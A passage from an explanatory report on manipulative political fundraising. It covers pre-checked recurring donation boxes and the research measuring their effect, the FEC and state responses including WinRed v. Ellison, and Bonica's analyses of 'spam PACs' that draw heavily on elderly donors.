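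Biden's officials said they rarely pre-checked a recurring option except on pages that people reached from an email or advertisement asking for repeat donations. On such a page, the checked box saves a click for someone who has already decided to give monthly, but elsewhere it can sign up people for repeat donations when they came to give once. Whether it is a dark pattern therefore depends partly on the message that led the donor there, and ActBlue later based its policy on this distinction.

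### Measuring the effect of the weekly box

Refund totals reflect several causes. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) isolated one, the switch from monthly to weekly charges. It studied 16 of the 20 Republican campaigns with the most WinRed donations, from 1 August 2020 to election day on 3 November. Eight switched their pre-checked box from monthly to weekly during September and October. The other eight offered monthly donations throughout, some with the box checked and some without. The researchers dated the switches from archived copies of each website.

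Comparing a campaign before and after its switch would not be enough, because donations of every kind were growing as the election approached. Comparing campaigns that switched with those that did not would not be enough either, because they differ in other ways. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which combines the two comparisons:

effect = (change at campaigns that switched) − (change over the same days at campaigns that did not)

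Suppose that weekly repeats rise from 3% to 12% of a campaign's money after it switches, while they rise from 3% to 4% at the others. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated effect is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. The design is "staggered" because the campaigns switched on different dates. A single piece of national news on one date is then less likely to explain the results. The full model is

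share of money from weekly repeats = usual level for this campaign + effect of the day + Σ β(*w*) × [1 if the campaign is *w* weeks from its switch, otherwise 0] + error

where *w* runs from five weeks before the switch to eight weeks after it, and each β(*w*) is the estimated effect in that week. The weeks before the switch serve as a check. If the campaigns were already drifting apart by then, the weekly box could not be the reason.

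In the week after the switch, the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% to 10.1%. The eight campaigns then received $63.3 million in weekly repeats, not counting the first donation in each series. Posner and colleagues attribute $43.5 million of this, or 10.6% of everything these campaigns raised after switching, to the weekly box. Donors did not make up for the repeats by choosing smaller amounts or giving less at other times.

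The main weakness is that campaigns chose when to switch. Trump's campaign switched after a bad month, and a campaign short of money may also change its appeals. The researchers argue that the exact day was unrelated to donors' behavior, and they got similar results when they left out the presidential committees or adjusted for each candidate's chance of winning. They also tried newer statistical methods, because the standard one can mislead when an effect varies over time or between campaigns. A sudden jump in identical donations exactly seven days apart, right after a page starts repeating donations weekly, is hard to explain without the pre-checked box.

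The $43.5 million estimate covers only the change from monthly to weekly boxes. It leaves out what the monthly boxes had already raised and does not separately measure the money bomb, so the full effect of pre-checking could be larger.

The weekly box had the largest effect on small donors, defined as people who had given less than $200 in that election cycle before 8 September. They were more likely than larger donors to start a weekly series because of the box, and a larger share of their money went to the repeat donations. The effect faded among people who had already started a weekly series, and by the fourth week it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it stayed large among people who had never started one. A pre-checked box can therefore keep working for as long as new donors arrive, whereas Obama's yellow highlighting lost its effect as the same subscribers got used to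 it.

The researchers found no differences by age, income, education or gender. This is weak evidence that none existed, because they had to infer the first three from donors' zip codes and gender from first names. Older people, who feature in many of the reported cases, may still have been especially likely to miss the box.

### Why refunds understate unintended giving

The weekly box caused an estimated $2.9 million in extra refunds, about one dollar for every fifteen it brought in. Refunds undercount accidental donations, because a donor gets one only after noticing the charge, learning that a refund is possible and deciding that the money is worth the effort. The low ratio therefore doesn't show that nearly all the donors were happy to give weekly. Millhouse reached the last of these steps but didn't pursue a refund. Other people cancel the remaining payments without asking for the earlier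 ones back, which leaves no refund in the records. Up to 43.5% of the weekly series ended before election day, though some of these were probably separate gifts that happened to be a week apart.

The data also end on election day, so the main estimate misses people like Turner's wife, who got her money back the week after.

Several findings suggest that donors signed up for weekly donations by accident. The weekly box raised refunds of weekly donations but had no detectable effect on refunds of other donations. Supporters who had turned against a candidate would presumably have wanted their one-time gifts back too, so this is also evidence against blaming the complaints on Trump's defeat. Many weekly donations continued after the election. In a small laboratory pilot, about half of the people who bought something because of a similar pre-checked box did not notice they had bought it.

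If the same proportion held for the campaigns' donors, roughly $22 million of the $43.5 million would have been unintended, more than seven times the extra refunds. This is only an illustration, because shoppers in a laboratory may pay less attention than people spending their own money, and real donors had later chances to notice. The true figure is probably between $2.9 million and $43.5 million. Posner and colleagues do not claim to know it, since they never asked donors what they had intended.

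After subtracting the extra refunds, the weekly box still brought in $40.6 million, so a campaign that waited for the refunds and deducted them all would still have chosen it as the winner. Refunds are a better measure than first-hour donations, but they miss much of the harm. Asking a sample of donors what they thought they had agreed to would capture more of it.

### The FEC asks Congress to act

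On 6 May 2021, a month after the Times investigation, the FEC's six commissioners, three from each party, voted unanimously to recommend that Congress ban pre-checked boxes for recurring donations (The Hill, *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes*). The FEC's *Commission transmits 2021 legislative recommendations* (2021) lists the ban among 14 requests. The commission said that people who found recurring charges on their accounts "regularly contacted" it, and that many did not recall authorizing them (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Campaign Fundraising Tactic Enters Congressional Spotlight*). The commission wanted campaigns to get a donor's affirmative consent, disclose the terms, send a receipt and cancel at once when asked.

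The commission needed Congress to act because the Federal Election Campaign Act, the law it enforces, did not address the subject. In 2018 the commission had considered a complaint about four unauthorized withdrawals by a Trump fundraising committee and found no violation of the act. It reached the same conclusion about Ted Cruz's Senate campaign, which had charged recurring donations after promising not to. Judge Benton recounts both cases in *WinRed, Inc. v. Keith M. Ellison* (2023).

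Companies that sell subscriptions face stricter rules. A federal law on online sales and many state laws require a customer's express consent before a company can charge a card repeatedly. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a pre-checked box does not count as express consent. The firm was unsure whether these laws covered political fundraising.

Members of Congress introduced bills in both chambers within weeks of the FEC's request. The House bill specified that "failing to uncheck a pre-checked box" is not consent. Although the FEC's commissioners had agreed unanimously across party lines, none of these proposals has become law. A later Senate bill, the *Rescuing Every Contributor from Unwanted Recurrences (RECUR) Act* (2024), would require campaigns to tell donors about recurring charges, but its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.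 The *Uncheck the Box Act* (2025), which would require affirmative consent for recurring donations in federal races, went to a House committee on 17 July 2025 and had advanced no further by June 2026.

### ActBlue limits the practice

ActBlue restricted pre-checked recurring donation boxes without a new law. In May 2021 a spokesperson told Bleeding Heartland that the platform had been phasing them out since the previous year, except for groups that explicitly asked for recurring donations (*Iowa campaign regulator may discuss pre-checked recurring donations*). But the Democrats' House and Senate campaign committees were still pre-checking boxes that spring. By early July ActBlue required groups that pre-checked the box to ask explicitly for recurring donations, according to NewDem Action Fund's *As ActBlue Bans Hidden Recurring Contributions* (2021). The fund, a Democratic group, had pledged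 in March not to use hidden recurring donations.

Under ActBlue's *Pre-set Recurring Form Policy and Approval Process*, a group can still use a form with recurring donations already selected if it first gets ActBlue's permission. Each email, text or web page that links to the form must ask for a recurring donation immediately before the link, in words such as "Will you pitch in $5 a month?" Any amount selected on the form must match the amount in the request. If one email contains several such links, each needs its own request nearby.

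People miss the box because most donors decide how much to give while reading the appeal, before they see the disclosure on the form. ActBlue's rule moves the disclosure into the appeal, so the pre-selected option on the form then matches a choice the donor has probably already made.

ActBlue contacts groups that break the rule, restricts their use of the feature until they comply, and withdraws it from repeat offenders. A platform can enforce such a rule more quickly than a regulator because every donation passes through its software. But it can enforce the rule only on its own customers, so ActBlue's policy does not apply to campaigns that use WinRed.

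### The state investigations and *WinRed v. Ellison*

The Democratic attorneys general of New York, Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota looked into both platforms in 2021, CNN's Schouten reported. On 29 April they wrote to WinRed asking for documents. WinRed refused, arguing that only federal law governs fundraising for federal elections, and sued to stop them. Its leaders accused the attorneys general of using their offices "for partisan gain", according to The NonProfit Times.

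Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, then sent WinRed a formal demand under state laws against consumer fraud and deceptive trade practices. Among other things, he asked for its "user interface testing" and for data on how many people chose recurring donations when the box was not pre-checked. Comparing that data with data from pages where the box was pre-checked would show how many recurring donations depended on the default. Campaigns and their vendors usually keep such results private.

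A federal district court dismissed WinRed's case in January 2022. It lacked jurisdiction over the three attorneys general from other states, and it rejected the claim against Ellison. WinRed appealed the Minnesota ruling to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.

The dispute was about preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Minnesota law lets the attorney general investigate only if he has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken a state law. WinRed argued that the Federal Election Campaign Act prevents states from applying their consumer laws to federal fundraising, so it could not have broken Minnesota's law and Ellison had no grounds to investigate.

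Benton, writing for the court in February 2023, rejected the middle step. Federal law can preempt state law in three ways, and he found that none applied:

- **Congress can override state law explicitly.** The act overrides state laws "with respect to election to Federal office", but an FEC regulation limits this to three subjects: how political committees organize and register, what money they disclose, and how much people can give and spend. The same regulation leaves states free to punish voting fraud, theft of ballots and "similar offenses". In 1981 the FEC had relied on this wording to let a city apply its littering law to political flyers. Benton reasoned that a ban on deception is closer to fraud than a ban on littering is.
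- **State law can conflict with federal law.** WinRed could obey both, because federal law does not require it to mislead anyone. Nor would a ban on deception get in the way of the act's main purpose, which is to limit corruption.
- **Federal law can cover a subject so fully that it leaves no room for the states.** Here the FEC itself had found that the act did not reach recurring donations, and had asked Congress to add rules on them.

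WinRed argued that the act shields anything related to federal fundraising. Benton answered that this would protect someone who requested donations at gunpoint, since the act does not prohibit assault. His reasoning from voting fraud to littering to donation forms is less persuasive, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because deceiving donors is not among the three subjects that the regulation reserves for federal law.

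Because of the third point, the FEC's unsuccessful request to Congress also supported the states' case. If Congress had passed a full set of rules on recurring donations, WinRed would have had a stronger argument that states should not intervene.

Judge Shepherd wrote separately. He agreed that the inquiry had to go ahead, but would have dismissed the appeal as premature because Minnesota had so far required WinRed only to hand over information. He also worried about how much sensitive material Ellison wanted from a political organization. For example, he thought the request for data on recurring donations made without a pre-checked box had at best a weak connection to the investigation. That seems mistaken, because a much higher rate of recurring donations on pages with the checked box would be some of the best evidence that donors were overlooking it. His concern about Ellison's request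 for the names of all WinRed clients that had used the boxes is easier to understand.

The court decided only that Minnesota could investigate, not whether the boxes were deceptive. In July 2023, a Connecticut judge gave the company that runs WinRed's website 30 days to answer that state's questions or swear that it had no relevant documents, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Court Decision Requiring WinRed to Comply* (2023). WinRed's political committee was still contesting Connecticut's authority over it. None of the four offices appears to have announced a settlement, a lawsuit or the end of its inquiry since then, and the test results Ellison requested do not appear to be public.

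### State laws that require consent

A law that prohibits pre-checked boxes is simpler to apply than a general ban on deception, which requires a state to show that a particular page was likely to mislead people. Maryland passed such a law in 2022. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, a political committee there must get a donor's affirmative consent before accepting a recurring contribution, and leaving a pre-checked box alone does not count as consent. California adopted a similar rule the same year in Section 85701.5 of the California Government Code (2022), which requires the request itself to be in a form that needs the donor's affirmative consent.

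A year earlier, Bainbridge and Cornwall (2021), lawyers at California's campaign finance regulator, had reviewed a draft of the bill in *Pre-Checked "Contribution" Boxes Resulting in Involuntary Recurring Payments to Candidates and Committees*. They supported the bill but identified two gaps. The draft punished campaigns without giving donors an express right to a refund. It also left unclear whether a campaign broke the law once, when the donor signed up, or again with every payment. A single penalty might be smaller than the donations, while a penalty for every payment could ruin a campaign over a vendor's mistake.

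These laws probably have little effect on the campaigns that made the boxes notorious. Under the FEC's regulation, only federal law can limit contributions to federal candidates, and a state rule about which contributions a campaign may accept is closer to such a limit than a general ban on deception is. *WinRed v. Ellison* did not decide whether federal law overrides such a rule. A federal rule, however, would not cover candidates for state office. Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, had been using pre-checked recurring donations for at least five months when the state's regulator chose in August 2021 not to seek limits on them, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Iowa campaign regulator won't seek limits to recurring donations*.

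### What WinRed allows now, and whether refunds fell

WinRed still lets campaigns set up the recurring option largely as they like. Its help page, *Advanced Recurring Settings*, says campaigns can use either buttons or a traditional checkbox. With buttons, a campaign can make "Donate Once" the default or leave the donor to choose. The page doesn't ban pre-checking a box, nor does it require the appeal to mention recurring donations, as ActBlue does. The money bomb's successor is the "Money Pledge", an additional donation on a stated date. WinRed sends a reminder three days before the charge and puts a cancellation link in the original receipt.

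In late September 2026 the NRCC, which in 2021 had threatened to report defectors, was running a page called *Stand with House Conservatives!* The NRCC presented the page as a "voter verification" and ended it with a request for money. Above the monthly option, it asked donors to "please keep this box" checked, which implies that the box was already checked. The page's web address also contained the setting "recurring=true". The NRCC asked donors to check a second box for an additional donation on 30 September, so that one may have started unchecked.

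Trump's committees vary in whether they pre-check the recurring donation box. The web address of one WinRed page from autumn 2026, *Trump Save America*, switches the recurring setting on, while that of the Trump National Committee's *SUPPORT TRUMP-VANCE 2024!* switches off both the recurring donation and the money pledge. These pages are too few to show how common pre-checking is, but they suggest that campaigns on WinRed still decide for themselves whether to use it.

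WinRed's *Introducing Recurring Retention* (October 2025) reported that congressional campaigns' lists of recurring donors grew by 125% between the 2020 and 2024 elections, but not how many of those donors had started from a pre-checked box. It also announced a feature that would offer donors a different frequency or a skipped month when they try to cancel. That could suit a donor who is short of money, but it adds a step for someone who never meant to sign up.

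The available figures do not show whether refunds fell after 2020. ActBlue's *While Republicans Cry Foul, Their Own Fundraising Platform Has Real Answers* (2026) puts WinRed's refund rate at nearly double ActBlue's. It also says that WinRed drew nearly seven times as many fraud complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, while processing about half as many contributions. ActBlue is WinRed's direct competitor, and it published these claims on the day its chief executive declined to answer questions from a Republican-led congressional committee. In 2020 Trump's refund rate was about five times Biden's, but that ratio compares two campaigns rather than two platforms, so the smaller gap in ActBlue's figures is not evidence of improvement.

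Even a clear fall in refunds would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that campaigns stopped pre-checking boxes, that donors learned to look for them, or that refunds became harder to get. According to ActBlue, WinRed gives donors 60 days to request a refund for a mistaken gift.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of any of these rules. Researchers could reverse the method that Posner and colleagues used, comparing recurring donations and refunds before and after July 2021 for ActBlue groups that had pre-checked the box and groups that had not. They could also compare state campaigns in Maryland and California with similar ones elsewhere. ActBlue's rule would be harder to study because it took effect within three months of heavy publicity about the boxes, which would have made some donors more careful even without the rule.

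## Political committees that live on fundraising messages

Spending records show that some political committees spend most of their money on raising more. Adam Bonica of Stanford University calls these groups spam PACs, which raise money by mass messaging and put a disproportionate share of it into further fundraising. (A "scam PAC" usually means something worse, a group whose operators pocket the donations.) Bonica published an analysis in 2025 of where the money went and another in 2026 of who had given it, both based on reports that PACs filed with the FEC.

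### What the 1.6% figure counts

Greg Berlin and Charles Starnes left the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee to found the consulting firm Mothership Strategies. In 2015 they also co-founded a PAC, End Citizens United, which became one of the firm's largest clients. The PAC told Bonica that Mothership has had no say in its decisions since 2016 and that it stopped hiring the firm more than three years ago.

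Writing for data4democracy, Bonica added up the finances of a network of PACs linked to the firm, including End Citizens United and the Progressive Turnout Project. They had raised about $678 million from individuals since 2018. He identified these uses of the money:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments to Mothership | $159 million |
| Other consulting and fundraising | $150 million |
| Salaries and payroll | $70 million |
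| One vendor that delivers text messages | $22.5 million |
| Canvassing by one contractor | $19 million |
| Candidates and party committees | At most $11 million |

Even if none of these categories overlap, almost $250 million remains unexplained. Bonica thought most of the spending he could not classify went to administration or to advertising that raised more money.

The $11 million is 1.6% of the total, and that percentage became the headline figure. Lehmann (2025), in *Those Constant Texts Asking You to Donate to Democrats Are Scams*, reported it under the line that only $1.60 of a $100 gift would reach the campaign. That claim is too broad, because the 1.6% covers donations to the PACs and excludes what candidates raised through Mothership for themselves. A $100 gift to a candidate who uses the firm goes to the candidate, who then has to pay the firm.

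The 1.6% also counts only money the PACs handed over. It leaves out canvassing, pay for staff who organize voters, and independent expenditures, which are ads and other election spending not coordinated with a candidate. A PAC that spent all its money on canvassing would score 0%. Federal law also keeps the figure low by limiting most large PACs to giving a candidate $5,000 per election.

A Mothership spokesperson called the analysis "completely inaccurate". The firm said it had directly raised over $400 million for its clients and had passed most of the money listed as going to Mothership on to the clients' other vendors, such as advertising companies. If so, the firm kept much less than $159 million. But the amount that reached candidates and parties would still be $11 million, and advertising can itself be fundraising.

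### 64 cents or 45 cents

Bonica's 2026 analysis uses a better measure, the share of donations that a group spends on fundraising. He applied it to the Progressive Turnout Project and seven affiliated PACs, which have the same treasurer, Harry Pascal. They had raised more than $390 million from individuals through 2025. By his count, about $20 million went to Democratic candidates or to independent expenditures supporting them, and about $100 million to field work, turnout programs and the staff who ran them. The groups spent another $20 million on administration and the remaining $249 million, or 64 cents of every dollar raised, on fundraising.

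On these figures, about 31% of the money went to election work, which shows how much the share depends on whether canvassing counts as election work. The 31% does not correct the 1.6%, because the Pascal PACs overlap with the Mothership network but are not identical to it.

The Progressive Turnout Project's lawyers said the group spent $177 million on fundraising, about 45 cents per dollar, and directed more than half its budget to contacting voters. Bonica's fundraising total is $72 million higher. About $48 million of that difference is Facebook advertising, which the group reported as "digital organizing" and Bonica counted as fundraising because nearly all the ads asked for money. Other disputed payments went to firms that specialize in soliciting donations. Excluding only the Facebook ads would lower Bonica's figure to about 52 cents per dollar.

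FEC forms let each group describe its spending in its own words, and an ad that attacks a Republican before asking for $15 may be meant both to persuade voters and to raise money. But the ads are in Meta's public library, so an outsider could take a random sample and count how many led to a donation page. Even the group's own figure is high, at nearly half of its donations spent on fundraising.

Bonica estimates that spam PACs together spent 70 to 75 cents per dollar raised in 2025. That was an off year, when groups may spend heavily on finding new donors, so their usual costs could be lower.

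### The people who donate a hundred times

FEC records give donors' names and addresses but not their ages. To estimate ages, Bonica matched more than 300 million donations, made from 2017 through 2025, to a national file of registered voters. Most matches shared a name and a street address, and he gave less weight to the others. Some matches will be wrong, for example where a father and son with the same name share a house. But random errors tend to pull a group's estimated age toward the average for all voters, so they are more likely to make an elderly donor base look younger than to make a younger one look elderly.

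He classified 145 Democratic-aligned PACs as spam PACs. He looked for these features:

- reliance on firms that specialize in high-volume digital fundraising
- a concentration of donors aged 65 or older
- dependence on a core of people who give extremely often
- high fundraising costs relative to donations

He then read the PACs' emails and texts to confirm that they used high-pressure tactics, and tested statistically whether the features tended to occur together.

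Lehmann (2026), in *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don’t Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising*, quotes the main finding that the PACs had raised $1.4 billion since 2017, almost half of it from about 138,000 people, fewer than 1% of Democratic donors. Each had given to these PACs at least 100 times, and their average age was 75. Bonica calls them "captive spam donors".

This result follows partly from the definition, because having old donors and frequent donors helped a PAC qualify for the list. A better test would select PACs only by their vendors and costs, then look at who gave. Bonica's figures for congressional candidates come closer to this. About 20% of Democratic candidates hired the firms that spam PACs use, and they raised $570 million from the 138,000 donors. The other 80% raised $37 million from them, about one-sixtieth as much per candidate. Prominent candidates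 are probably more likely to hire these firms, which would explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

The word "captive" also may not fit every donor in this group. A monthly gift from January 2017 through December 2025 would add up to 108 donations, so a contented supporter could qualify. Half of $1.4 billion divided among 138,000 people is about $5,000 each over nine years, which many retired people can afford. The extreme cases are harder to explain that way. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility in Indianapolis gave more than 25,000 times, an average of more than seven donations a day over the nine years, for a total of over $250,000.

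Mothership's lawyers replied that older Americans are more politically engaged and have more money to give, so a pool of older donors is natural. They called Bonica's age estimates unreliable, yet cited a study he wrote with the political scientist Jake Grumbach that used the same method. That study found a median age of 59 among people who gave to candidates in 2020, well below 75. The comparison is not quite fair to the firm, because it sets everyone who gave at least once against people who gave 100 times. The best comparison would be with people who gave just as often to ordinary campaigns.

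### How one message finds the people who will respond

A sender does not need to know anyone's age to end up with mostly elderly donors. Suppose that a list contains 10,000 people who are susceptible to pressure and 990,000 who are not. The sender tests a calm email against an alarming one. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Calm email | Alarming email |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from the 10,000 susceptible people | 200 (2%) | 500 (5%) |
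| Donations from the other 990,000 | 396 (0.04%) | 198 (0.02%) |
| Total | 596 | 698 |
| Share from susceptible people | 34% | 72% |

If the average gift is the same, the alarming email raises 17% more money than the other email, even though it halves donations from 99% of the list. An A/B test that reports only totals would hide that drop, as would any automated system that optimizes the same number.

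The next test can make the problem worse. The Obama campaign eventually tested its emails only on past donors, because other people answered too slowly. If a sender did the same here with the people who had answered the alarming email, 72% of the test group would be susceptible, and the results would mostly show what works on susceptible people. Campaigns also exchange and sell donor lists, so one response to an alarming message brings more messages from other groups.

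Bonica had assumed that the messages became so strange through a long series of A/B tests. He rejected this explanation in his 2025 follow-up, *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors*, after noticing how closely the messages resembled scams aimed at old people. He compared them to "Nigerian prince" emails, whose obvious falseness filters out skeptics.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than he suggests. Scammers and fundraisers could have arrived at the same tricks independently by keeping whatever brought in money, or fundraisers could have copied a trick and kept it because it won a test. Filtering out skeptics also makes more sense for scammers, who must spend hours on each person who replies. A PAC loses almost nothing when a skeptic opens a donation page and leaves. It seems more likely that the PACs tolerate driving skeptics away than that they aim to do it, but only the firms'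 internal records could settle the question.

Lawyers for the Democrats' House and Senate campaign committees denied that either targets elderly people, saying neither "has the technology or data to do so". Bonica answered that his 2026 analysis was about who responds and made no claim about targeting. That is true of the analysis, but he had made the claim elsewhere. He wrote in his 2025 follow-up that "the targeting is deliberate", and in KQED's *Inside the Democrats’ Campaign Spam Machine* he said that the parties had resorted to targeting vulnerable seniors. His later position is more defensible, since donation records show who gave but not whom the sender meant to target.

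However, the committees' answer doesn't address the main problem. A group that learns that most of its frequent donors are in their seventies, and that some give several times a day, can limit how often it asks them for money, even if it never targeted them.

People aged 65 and over make up 14% of Meta's adult users in the US, but they accounted for between 70% and 85% of the views of fundraising ads from the largest spam PACs on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike an email list, an ad platform has software that helps choose who sees each message, so the selection of an audience can begin before anyone responds.

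### Two outlets drop the investigation

Bonica published the 2026 analysis himself after two outlets decided not to. *With Fear and Favor* (Bonica, 2026) gives his account of the first decision. The New York Times opinion section invited him to write the piece and scheduled it for 17 February. On 13 February, lawyers for the two party committees sent a letter demanding that the Times not publish it. Bonica says the piece went through four rounds of fact-checking, that a Times data journalist replicated the analysis, and that the legal department cleared it in April. The Times dropped it in May. Editors told him it was too investigative for the opinion section and questioned whether the fact-checkers had the skills to assess the data.

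The Times disputes part of this. Lehmann reports that the paper later said the piece had never been fully fact-checked. A spokesperson also told Bonica that such projects often go unpublished, and that the paper does not withhold vetted journalism just because outsiders disagree with it.

The Bulwark, a political news site, then took up the piece and received letters from lawyers for Mothership and the Progressive Turnout Project. In *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam*, Bonica (2026) blames the site's publisher, a political consultant. He says the site asked for a rewrite that removed important findings, and that he refused.

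The dispute has little bearing on whether the numbers are right. Bonica has posted his data and code, including notes on how he classified more than 50,000 payments, so other researchers can check the numbers without relying on anyone's account of the editing.

### Republican committees and elderly donors

Bonica's two analyses cover only Democratic-aligned PACs. He told KQED that Republicans began earlier and behave much worse. Most of the independent evidence about Republicans comes from journalists.

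PACs of this kind have existed on the right for years. ProPublica investigated the Conservative Majority Fund, which had raised nearly $10 million since mid-2012, mainly from loyal conservative donors, many of them elderly. Of that, it gave $48,400, or about 0.5%, to candidates and committees, compared with 1.6% for the Mothership network on much the same measure.

In 2024 CNN published an investigation of elderly donors to both parties. In *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*, the reporters say they searched federal records for people who had given most and most often through WinRed and ActBlue, and contacted more than 300 of the top elderly donors and their relatives. The first person they reached was a man in his 80s who had given more than $400,000 to Trump and other Republicans. His son said the man had dementia and did not know how much he had given.

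*DONATE NOW* (Spichak and Marvar, 2024) covers 52 cases involving people with dementia, in which donors gave a total of more than $6 million over five years, often $5 or $10 at a time. Some made over 100 donations in a day as messages arrived from several campaigns at once. Trump's campaign directly received more than $400,000 from donors in the investigation, and two Democratic PACs received over $120,000 each. *Deceptive fundraising tactics are tricking the elderly into blowing their life savings* (Baio, 2024) reports that one 78-year-old woman gave $200,000 to Democratic groups without realizing it, while taking fewer showers to save money.

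CNN looked for the most extreme donors, so its cases can't show how common the problem is. These donors gave an average of about $115,000 each, more than 20 times the average for Bonica's 138,000 donors. But the reporters also asked donors what they thought they had done, which donation records don't include. Several believed they were corresponding personally with a politician.

CNN's reporters found Republican messages more aggressive and misleading overall than Democratic ones. Between January 2022 and June 2024, the Federal Trade Commission received 803 complaints about WinRed and 120 about ActBlue. These counts are incomplete because many families learned of the donations only when a reporter called, and some donors were too embarrassed to tell anyone.

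An earlier New York Times analysis of refunds to Californians in 2020, quoted in Raw Story's *'Kid in a candy store'*, found less difference between the parties. The average age of refund recipients was almost 66 on WinRed and nearly 65 on ActBlue. In both parties, donors aged 70 or older received more than four times as much in refunds as donors under 50. This is evidence of elderly donors' losses that doesn't depend on how Bonica chose his PACs, but it does not prove that older people make more mistakes per dollar, because they also give more.

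For *How a record cash haul vanished for Senate Republicans*, Goldmacher obtained an internal budget from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's official committee for Senate races. It gives the best view of the finances. Between June 2021 and January 2022, the committee spent $23.3 million on finding new donors, who gave $6.1 million in that time. A committee can accept an early loss if new donors keep giving, but the budget projected that only the first month's spending would make a profit by the November election and that the other seven months together would lose a little.

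The NRSC also sent texts with a question such as "Should Biden resign?" followed by "Reply YES to donate". Anyone who had saved a card with WinRed and answered "YES" donated at once, although the texts often did not name the recipient. RoboKiller, a company that blocks spam, estimated that tens of millions of these texts went out. WinRed eventually stopped the practice, and the NRSC resumed it with its name in the message. The NRSC's refunds rose from less than $2 million in 2020 to more than $8 million, or 6.6% of individual donations, compared with 1.67% for its Democratic counterpart.

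An NRSC spokesperson said the spending had tripled its contact list, added 160,000 donors and would benefit the party "for cycles to come". The NRSC later announced that it had raised $88 million in 2025, its best off year since 2021, while cutting fundraising costs. The record is modest because the only off year in between was 2023, and the total does not show how much came from the donors recruited in 2021.

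### Why each group sends one more message

Suppose that 50 groups write to the same donors. One more message brings its sender $10,000 now, but annoys people who would otherwise have given the 50 groups $30,000 later. If they share the loss equally, the sender loses $600 and comes out $9,400 ahead. Each of the other groups has the same reason to send a message. When all 50 do, each one gains $10,000 and loses $30,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

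If an extra message raises *g* now and costs *N* groups a total of *L* later, split equally, the sender gains money overall when *g* > *L*/*N*, but the groups together gain only when *g* > *L*. The gap between these thresholds widens as more groups share the same donors. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, after the overgrazing of shared pasture.

Groups have different stakes in the donor pool. A party committee expects to raise money for decades, so it bears more of the loss and has more reason to hold back. A PAC that may close after the election has very little reason to do so. A consulting firm's interest depends on its contract. If the firm earns a percentage of what it raises, it gains from any message that brings in money, even if the client would have done better without that message.

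Bonica argues that candidates who refuse to use these tactics risk falling behind those who use them, so he wants party leaders to stop hiring the firms. But since Hakeem Jeffries became the House Democratic leader, his campaign has paid more than $6 million to Sapphire Strategies, a competitor of Mothership. Bonica estimates that the average age of Jeffries's donors rose from 54 in the 2018 election cycle to 73 in the 2026 cycle, though Jeffries's greater prominence may also have changed who gives to him. His office declined to comment on the record.

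Defenders of spam PACs usually argue that they bring the party money it would not otherwise have had. Whether they do depends on what donors would have done instead. Suppose a PAC has 36 cents of each dollar left after fundraising, as Bonica estimates for the Pascal network, and a candidate would have had 80 cents left. The party then gains only if fewer than 45% of the dollars would have gone to candidates anyway, because 45% of 80 cents is 36 cents. Klar and Piston's experiments, in which competing appeals mainly redirected donations, suggest that the share could be substantial. Nobody seems to have measured it for spam PAC donors.

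### Are donors running out?

Bonica warns that aggressive fundraising has already depleted the Republicans' base of small donors and that Democrats are heading the same way. He points out that small and mid-sized donors gave Republicans less in 2024 than in 2022. This gives his argument some support, because presidential years normally bring in more than midterms and the party was out of the White House both times.

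The 2026 figures seem to support it, at least in part. Political Wire's *The GOP's Big Small Donor Problem* (2026) quotes Politico's count of roughly 1.5 million WinRed donors in the 2026 election cycle, down from 2.2 million in 2022. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, had about as many donors on ActBlue as all Republican candidates and committees combined. Some of the fall in WinRed donors probably reflects the change of president, since Republicans were giving to oppose a Democratic president in 2022 and their own party held the White House in 2026.

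Trump is also an exception. No one used these tactics more aggressively, yet Political Wire's *Grassroots Supporters Are Refilling Trump's War Chest* (2026) reported in December, a month after his party's heavy midterm defeat, that small donors were still sending him money. If messages alone exhausted donors, his should have been among the first to leave. Republican donors may have tired of other candidates, or may never have been very attached to those candidates.

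It is also unclear why the Senate committee's online donations fell by 37% between the first and second quarters of 2022. Donors may have been exhausted, but the committee had stopped running Facebook fundraising ads in April, and inflation was reducing online donations to Republicans everywhere.

Overall, Democratic donors show no sign of running out. *ActBlue Says It Just Had Its Best Q2 Ever* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that ActBlue processed $586 million in the second quarter of 2026, its best for that quarter in a midterm cycle. ActBlue's *The Surge Before the Blue Wave* (2026) reports $833 million for the third quarter, the most in any quarter outside a presidential year. More than 3 million people gave through the platform in 123 days. ActBlue had 1.4 million small donors in the whole 2014 cycle, when the Democratic congressional committee was sending emails headed "all hope is lost".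 The two counts use different definitions, but a decade of alarming messages did not stop the number of donors from growing.

*Morning Digest* (Nir and Singer, 2026) reports that Democrats running for Congress and their independent allies raised $499 million in the third quarter, against $194 million for Republicans. Democrats also led in fundraising in all nine Senate races charted in *Democrats post "mind-blowing" numbers ahead of 2026 midterms* (Nichols, 2026). In April, *4 charts show where money is going in the midterms* (OPB, 2026) found that donors were enthusiastic about candidates in competitive races but negative about the national party. That pattern is consistent with a loss of trust in the committees that send the most alarming messages, though donors had other reasons to be unhappy with the party after 2024.

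Record totals do not disprove Bonica's warning either. Anger at a president can bring in new donors faster than messages drive old ones away, and the losses would then appear only when the anger faded. A better test is to compare the share of donors who give again in the next election among those who received many messages and those who received few. Donors who get more messages usually gave more to begin with, so a fair comparison would have to assign the number of messages at random.

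In the Obama campaign's 2012 More Email Experiment, people who received extra emails gave more. The experiment covered a single sender and ended with the election. To measure the damage to a shared pool of donors, many groups would have to agree to write less often to the same randomly chosen donors for several years, and the groups that gain most from frequent messages have the least reason to take part.

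## How campaigns use language models to write, test and converse

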